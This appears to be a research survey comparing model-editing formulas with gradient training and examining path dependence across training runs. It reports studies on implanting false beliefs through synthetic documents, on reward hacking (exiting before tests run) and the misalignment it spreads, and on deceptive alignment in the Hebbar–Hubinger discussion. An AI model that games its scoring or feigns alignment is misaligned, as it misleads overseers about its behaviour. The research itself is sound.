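Questions that need two facts in sequence are especially hard. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5% of direct questions after ROME edits but only 12.5% of questions that combined facts. Part of the problem is the layer where the edit is made. To name the currency used at the Space Needle, the model has to identify the country and then look up its currency. An edit in a late layer supplies the country after the layers that could have used it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "hopping too late". Repeating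 the edit nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of at least 15.5 points, but somewhat damaged unrelated facts and fluency.

### The same sentence by both routes

These failures would be evidence against formulas only if gradient descent did better with the same fact. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) inserted one new sentence at a time into a small Llama model, using either MEMIT or ordinary training on that sentence. It scored questions whose answer appears in the sentence separately from those whose answer only follows from it. The paper's method, also called PropMEND, is a version of MEND whose hypernetwork was trained on questions about the consequences of other facts.

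| Method | Answer in the sentence | Answer follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Gradient training, all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| Sentence in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Gradient training was far better at making the model repeat the sentence, but it added nothing on the consequences. MEMIT did slightly better there.

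The scores are low partly because the test used obscure people and places that the model knew little about. Liu, Durrett and Choi therefore wrote a second test in which an invented person or company is linked to well-known things, such as countries. A small Qwen model scored 8.0% without an edit, 12.0% after gradient training, 16.0% after MEMIT and 63.1% with the text in its prompt. So the model could work out most of the consequences from the text, but neither gradient training nor MEMIT put the information into the weights in a form it could use as well.

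Given the same text, PropMEND reached 64.0% on this test. But when the questions involved things and relations absent from the hypernetwork's training, it fell to 17.7%, while prompting still reached 51.9%. PropMEND's ability to carry a fact over to its consequences came largely from training on similar facts.

### How deeply a model holds a fact

Gradient training does much better when it gets more than a sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a recent event that didn't happen, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and used three methods to implant it:

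- **Prompting:** a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing:** they split the description into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They then trained a LoRA adapter on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

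The tests covered more than repeating the fact. A model trained on the false fact that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about kitchen safety and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Slocum and colleagues also told the models that they had been trained on something false, and had another language model argue against the fact over four turns. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to see whether the models represented the implanted claims in the same way as true ones.

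AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest. Prompted models used the false facts in indirect tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents used the facts and mostly defended them, except for the most absurd ones. The model trained on an inverse cube law, for instance, applied it to physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. In a stricter test on an 8-billion-weight model, a classifier trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths failed on all the false events set after the model's training data ended, and on three of the five set before.

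Much of this success comes from the variety of the documents. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with 40,000 texts that only paraphrased the description, keeping the number of texts the same, models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Both versions used gradient descent, so the difference came from the text. AlphaEdit did not consistently improve when given more rewordings of each claim, but these were still isolated sentences.

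The success also doesn't require a complicated change to the weights. Rank-one adapters, which have the same simple form as ROME's update, did poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. An adapter can change many tables at once, whereas ROME changes one, so this doesn't prove that a single ROME-style edit could hold a fact as deeply.

Even a fact that passes these tests may not influence later learning as expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, such as quitting a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. A prompt during training that calls the hacking acceptable prevents this spread. Jose and Stastny put the same message into about 56,000 documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them before it learned to hack. The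 model then endorsed the message and defended it in debate. But after learning to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misaligned behaviour over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

Documents steered later learning when they created a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, but not when they had to override an association the model already had.

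### Gradient steps or richer documents

The gap between AlphaEdit and document training could come from gradient descent, which can adjust many layers together until they all use the fact. It could also come from the training text, because 40,000 documents spell out connections that a list of sentences leaves out. Slocum and colleagues based their documents on descriptions that included some implications of each fact, so a few of the "consequences" in the tests may have appeared in that text.

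Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, varied both the method and the training material on Qwen3-32B. In their distillation method, a copy of the model answers questions with a short background story in its prompt, and the edited model learns to give the same answers, usually without the story. These are the results on invented facts when the model reasons step by step and has also learned from the copy's reasoning:

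| Method | States the new fact | Answers questions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 35.5% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on reworded direct questions | 99.3% | 27.1% |
| Distillation, direct questions | 99.4% | 60.8% |
| Distillation, questions that depend on the fact | 97.9% | 83.0% |

Replacing the formula with ordinary fine-tuning added 13 points on dependent questions, and changing the training data added another 56. The 13 points may overstate the benefit of gradient steps, because AlphaEdit's model stated the new facts 97.6% of the time when it answered immediately but often failed to when it reasoned first. Gao and colleagues also found that stories worked better than bare facts for every method they tested with both. When given a bare fact, the copy sometimes treated it in its reasoning as something the user wanted it to accept, and the edited model learned to do the same.

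A model doesn't always need more text about a fact's consequences to carry the fact over to them. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) gave a person a new nationality and then tested questions such as "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, and 27% when specially written reasoning exercises were added. The model's internal representation of "the country she is a citizen of" usually still resembled the old country more than the new one. When Shi replaced it with the model's own representation of the new country, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

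Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the phrase's representation towards that of the new country. This raised accuracy on the original questions to 71%, without training on any multi-step questions. The unedited model had scored 54% on the same chains with its original facts. According to Shi, AlphaEdit also moves the representation towards the new country, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, and the edited model answers such questions to the extent that the representation moves.

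So gradient steps alone are unlikely to explain the gap. In the two-input example, the formula and gradient descent reach the same weights if they have the same targets for the new and stored keys. ROME's target is an output that makes the model say the new answer, and Shi's result suggests that this may be the wrong target. Gradient descent could still matter when it trains many layers together, because the best target for one layer then depends on the others.

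The comparison still missing is with a formula given the full set of documents. An experiment could implant each fact in four ways, by applying either a formula or gradient descent to either one sentence or the full set. All four versions would change the same layers. Researchers would match the versions on how reliably they reproduce the fact, then compare them on consequences that no document mentions.

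One could use the documents in a formula by running the model with them in its prompt and recording what the chosen layers output while it answers questions. A least-squares solve would then find the weight changes that best reproduce those outputs without the documents in the prompt. If this worked as well as gradient training on the documents, the content of the documents would explain the gap. If it failed on the consequences while gradient training succeeded, the more likely explanation would be that gradient training adjusts the layers together.

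## Do different training runs with the same loss behave differently?

Two models can state a new fact equally reliably and still differ on what follows from it. Similarly, training the same network twice on the same data can produce two networks that have the same loss but behave differently. In that case, training has a range of possible results, and a method that computes the weights directly can at most produce a network within that range.

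Researchers test how much behaviour can vary at the same loss by repeating the training and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Some experiments instead change the optimiser or the order of the training stages.

### Equal scores on the standard test

In the best-known early experiment, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs from MNLI, the collection used for training, every copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% right, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

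The next test used sentence pairs designed to detect a model that only compares words. Such a model will label "the lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% for the worst copy to 66.2% for the best, while guessing would give 50%. The copies were fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories, so the seed mainly affected how much a copy relied on shared words.

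D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging and language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Unlike in the two-weight example, neither the training data nor an ordinary test set is enough to choose between the networks.

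In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different starting weights and tested each network on both ordinary and altered photographs.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
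| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The runs differ in how badly they do on pixelated photographs, so a misleading clue in the training data can't be the only cause, since it should hurt every run about equally. The data must not fully determine how a network handles these photographs. Similarly, BERT models trained to work out whom a pronoun refers to all had an accuracy of 96.0% to 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a model's gender associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had little to do with the model's accuracy.

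Some of the spread between runs comes only from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated how much, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but on unlimited new data it would have been about 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so there were real differences in quality between those runs. Test-set noise matters for gaps of a point or less, but it can't explain a gap between 0% and 66%.

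*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports the pattern seen in BERT in a more recent speech-recognition model, trained six times with different random seeds but the same starting weights. On recordings like those used in training, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest. Further runs without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, suggested that the order of the data was the main cause, though they did not control for small random differences in the hardware's arithmetic.

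### How early the outcome is fixed

If runs end in different places, there must be some point at which they part. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for it like this:

1. Train a network for some number of steps.
2. Make two copies and finish training each one with a different random data order and different random changes to the images.
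3. Blend the two final sets of weights in varying proportions and measure the error of every blend.

Two networks are linearly mode connected if no blend of them has an error more than about two points above the average of their errors. This means that error stays low along the straight line between their weights. Copies made later in training are more likely to end up connected, and the experiment measures how late they need to be made.

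| Network | Data | Training needed before the copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, the blends did no better than guessing for every network except LeNet. Giving later copies a full-length training run after the split made no difference on CIFAR-10, so those copies don't stay connected only because they have less time to drift apart.

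A barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they behave differently. Konda's elliptic-curve transformers had large barriers between them and still agreed on about 99% of the test curves. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the BERT copies from the 2019 experiment behaved differently when barriers separated them. Those copies all started from the same pre-trained weights, so any barrier between them is less likely to come from a mere reordering of hidden units.

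The copies that did well on the trick sentences were connected to one another, and so were the copies that did badly. The loss rose between the two groups, even on ordinary MNLI sentences. Juneja and colleagues then sorted the copies into two clusters using only the loss barriers between them on ordinary sentences. Copies in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. The clusters predicted performance on the trick sentences much better than the sharpness of the loss around each solution did. Networks trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed two clusters.

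Longer training didn't generally move runs out of the worse cluster. Some near the boundary drifted towards the better one, but those near the middle became more firmly separated as training went on. An early check might therefore show which strategy a run will end up with. The two clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary sentences, so a close look at those scores might have partly shown which strategy a run had learned.

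### Starting from yesterday's weights

Companies often receive new data every day and would like to continue training yesterday's model instead of starting again. This is called a warm start. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) tested it by training networks on half of a dataset until they converged, then on all of it. It compared these networks with ones trained on the whole dataset from random weights.

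| Model, optimiser and data | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD, CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| Logistic regression, SGD, CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

These accuracies were measured on new images. On the training images, the warm-started ResNet was as accurate as the other one. Warm-starting barely reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, as one would expect because its loss is convex.

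A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower the final test accuracy. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size recovered it, but training then took about as long as a fresh start, and the final weights were very different from those of the first round. Ash and Adams got better results with a method they call "shrink and perturb", which multiplies all the old weights by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round. It closed most of the accuracy gap and still took less time than starting fresh.

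Liu and colleagues reached bad solutions by first training networks to memorise, which is a more extreme case of the same effect. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) calls this effect primacy bias, meaning that early data change how well a network can fit later data. In its experiments, small image networks learned random labels and then a real task, and learning the random labels first harmed wider networks less.

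### Repeated pretraining of language models

Pretraining a language model takes so much computation that it is rarely repeated. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs of the Pythia language models. With the originals, this gives ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changes both the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches.

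Many of the measurements were similar from run to run. Models of the same size had nearly the same average accuracy on multiple-choice tests whatever the seed, with two exceptions. Simple classifiers could also extract grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity about equally well for every seed. Large changes happened at similar points in training. For example, the models began to give answers that weren't random around step 1,000 of 143,000. Earlier studies had found that induction heads, attention units that help a model continue repeated text, form at about that point.

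Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On two science tests, κ between seeds was about 0.5 for most of training. If chance alone gave 25% agreement, a κ of 0.5 would mean two models chose the same answer 62.5% of the time. These are small models that get many questions wrong, and two models that both get a question wrong can choose different answers.

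The two exceptions were 410-million-weight models whose loss suddenly jumped during training. Statistics of the weights, such as average size and spread, departed from their usual course well before the models' scores fell. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identifies the same two runs using the probabilities they assign to text.

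Larger language models trained from different random seeds may agree more than smaller ones do. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. At first, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability. They then became more alike before sharply diverging. After that, all but the smaller models slowly became more alike again, and this happened faster in larger models. The models agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

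Results on grammar are similar. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three seeds agreed closely on most of the constructions tested, and the larger disagreements tended to occur where accuracy was low. The seed seems to matter least where the training data contain plenty of evidence for one answer. That fits the BERT results, since MNLI contains few sentences on which ignoring word order would increase a model's loss.

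Changing the order of the text may have a slightly larger effect than changing the starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds this in Pythia models with 160 million weights, where researchers had varied the two separately, but the 2025 measurements on 300-million-weight models had shown almost no difference between the two effects. Deliberately sorting the text doesn't seem to create new phases of training. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), models that received the same text in different orders went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each.

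### The same features in different encodings

Two networks could rely on the same features of the data and still store them differently. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Grokking vs. Learning*, using two tasks whose features are well understood. For each task, they trained some networks so that accuracy on new examples rose steadily along with training accuracy, and others so that it rose only after a delay, which is called grokking. They changed only the size of the starting weights, and larger ones led to grokking.

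The first task uses the Ising model, a simple physics model of a magnet as a grid on which every site points up or down. Below a certain temperature most sites point the same way, and above it they point up or down at random. The network had to tell these two cases apart. Manning-Coe and colleagues chose the training grids so that the most reliable clue was the energy, which is higher when more neighbouring sites point in opposite directions. In networks trained by either route, the activity of every unit in the final layer followed the energy almost perfectly.

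The other task was modular addition with modulus 113. Networks that grokked and networks that learned steadily both used waves, as Gromov's formula does. A score for how strongly each unit concentrates on a single frequency averaged 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. A unit that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency should score near 0.5.

To compare the encodings, they removed the smallest weights in each layer and averaged the accuracy over every possible fraction removed. They defined a network's compressibility as 1/(1 − a), where a is that average. A network with perfect accuracy until 90% of its weights were removed, and zero accuracy after that, would have a compressibility of 10.

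On modular addition, grokked networks were all about equally compressible. Networks that learned steadily were more compressible when they started with smaller weights. In the most extreme case, Manning-Coe and colleagues could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, about five times the compression they achieved with grokked networks. But that case also required stronger weight decay, and the network's wave structure had begun to break down.

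The result about encodings is less general than the one about features. Compressibility rose with the training loss, so these networks didn't all have the same loss. The effect disappeared when the batch size was raised from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the Ising task. The shared features appeared in both tasks. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract on the same research, also reports them for MNIST.

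If a method for computing weights without gradient descent produced the right features in an unusual encoding, the network would predict well but might respond differently to later compression or training than one trained by gradient descent.

### Different optimisers

Pascanu and colleagues, who found less forgetting with Shampoo on scrambled MNIST images, also trained a small network on the ordinary digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network ended up accurate only on the last pair when trained with Adam, even at a smaller learning rate, but kept some ability on the earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo, though it still forgot. Shampoo made the hidden layer's representations of different digits less similar, so learning a new pair interfered less with the old ones.

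An optimiser can also be designed to favour particular solutions. If we multiply each weight's step by a power of that weight's current size, weights near zero hardly move and training mostly changes the few large ones. The squared-weight model earlier had much the same effect because of the form of its weights. Pascanu and colleagues accept that rewriting the model can often have the same effect, but point out that people who fine-tune an existing model can change the optimiser but can't easily change the architecture.

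These tests show that the optimiser can change what a network retains. They used small networks and simple images, so they don't show how much this matters for large language models.

### The order of training stages

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it on example answers. They often add a stage such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) asked whether the last text used in pretraining affects what happens two stages later.

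In one experiment, researchers continued pretraining an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, separately on 500 million tokens from each of six sources. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the models trained on these two sources scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

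The web-text model and the safety-text model then went through identical DPO, which rewarded helpfulness and made both refuse less. The web-text model's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety-text model's by 24.0. With reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task instead of DPO, their refusal rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively, although both models learned the arithmetic equally well.

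The first two models had seen different data, so comparing them doesn't test path dependence in the strict sense. To test it, Lu and colleagues gave two more models the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. For three sets of harmful requests, the table shows how many points of refusal each of these models lost during DPO.

| Last text in pretraining | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
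|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The order alone made a large difference, but the effect also depended on how much pretraining came before the safety text. When the 500 million tokens of safety text equaled about 1% of the earlier pretraining, they preserved 9.1 more points of refusal than web text did. The difference fell to 3.0 points at 0.1%, with a lot of variation between seeds, and to 0.5 points at about 0.01%. A small amount of safety text at the end of a very long pretraining run may therefore have almost no effect on refusal.

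The safety text also did not clearly make the model safer. The model refused harmless requests more often too, and a classifier for harmful output showed at most a weak difference between the models.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mixing some of the data for a later training stage into pretraining helped models retain what they learned in that stage when they were fine-tuned further. Performance right after that stage didn't predict the size of this benefit.

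### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. One concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it keep or pursue some other goal. A deceptive model and an honest one could have the same training loss, so which one training produces may depend on the path it takes.

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence in their Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They ask what would follow if it were strong or weak, and stay mostly neutral on how strong it is.

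| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a check halfway through training predict the final model? | Often, because early properties persist | Not reliably, because later changes can erase them |
| Can an early intervention steer the result? | Yes, possibly with a small change | Probably not |
| Will two laboratories with slightly different procedures get similar models? | Perhaps not | Probably |
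| How can we predict the result? | Follow the order in which features form | Compare the possible final models by a general rule, such as simplicity |

In one example, training can produce either a feature that makes the model accept correction or one that makes it deceptive, but not both. Each develops from a different earlier feature. If path dependence is high, researchers who find the earlier feature know which feature training will produce and may be able to change the outcome. If path dependence is low, a more efficient mechanism may later replace both features, along with any safety property that had looked stable.

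The two cases also call for different arguments about how likely deceptive alignment is. If path dependence is low, one can ask which kind of model fits the training data most simply, but if it is high, the likelihood could depend on, for example, whether a model acquires a goal of its own before or after it understands what its trainers want.

High path dependence would have drawbacks too. It would make a safe result harder for other laboratories to reproduce. It would also undermine plans to make training favour, say, the smallest possible mechanism for a task, because training could follow a path that never reaches that mechanism.

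The experiments give mixed support to early checks. The BERT clusters suggest that one could identify a run's strategy well before training ends. In PolyPythias, however, predicting a model's final score from the statistics of its weights took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Early properties can also persist undetected, a difficulty that the table leaves out. Lu and colleagues' models depended on the training path, yet the usual tests after SFT couldn't distinguish them. The experiments measured properties such as reliance on shared words and the loss of refusals, not deception, which may or may not follow the same pattern.

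### Runs that agree but are easy to nudge

Some readers of the post thought current networks have very little path dependence, because repeated training runs usually give much the same result. Others replied that agreement between random runs doesn't show that path dependence is low. If all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same kind of network, repeating the training would almost certainly never produce another kind, but a simple deliberate change might still produce it every time.

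One small demonstration used a two-layer ReLU network, 500 units wide, to separate points on a plane. Training with no penalty on the weights produced one boundary between the classes. Penalizing the weights' absolute values for roughly the first 100 steps, then removing the penalty, produced a different boundary, which was still there after 5,000 more steps. A random start would be extremely unlikely to lead to this second boundary.

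The other side accepted that nudges like this probably work but didn't want to call it path dependence, since the path makes hardly any difference in the runs people actually do. The disagreement is partly about the word, but ordinary variation and the effect of deliberate changes matter for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a published training recipe will give the same model again needs to know how much ordinary runs vary. The effect of deliberate changes matters more to someone who hopes to steer training, or fears that another person will. In Lu and colleagues' models, repeating the later stages with three different seeds changed the average loss of refusal by only about a point, while reversing the order of two texts changed it by 10 to 19 points, depending on the test.

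Path dependence may also vary too much between models and training procedures for there to be a general answer. A warm start lowered a ResNet's performance by several points of accuracy but barely affected logistic regression, and copies of LeNet stayed connected from the beginning of training while copies of ResNet-50 did not. If some training procedures depend heavily on the path and others hardly at all, developers could choose between them. Low path dependence is harder to establish than high path dependence, because it requires showing that two networks behave alike on practically all inputs, including those that nobody has thought to test.

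### Models that shape their own training data

In almost all of these experiments, the training data were fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and trains on the results, so its early behaviour affects what it learns from later. Suppose a model writes ten answers, and the only two correct ones happen to use British spelling. Training then makes British spelling more likely, along with correct answers. More of the next batch will use British spelling, including more of the correct answers, so the habit can grow even though spelling doesn't affect the score.

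A different seed might have led to American spelling, and the two models could earn equal scores while differing in a habit that neither the task nor the scoring required. The same feedback could affect more important habits, such as how a model reasons before it answers. This feedback doesn't arise when a model learns to predict a fixed collection of text, so we can't infer much about it from the stability of the Pythia runs. Lu and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but they compared models with different pretraining and didn't test whether small early differences in a model's own answers grow over time.
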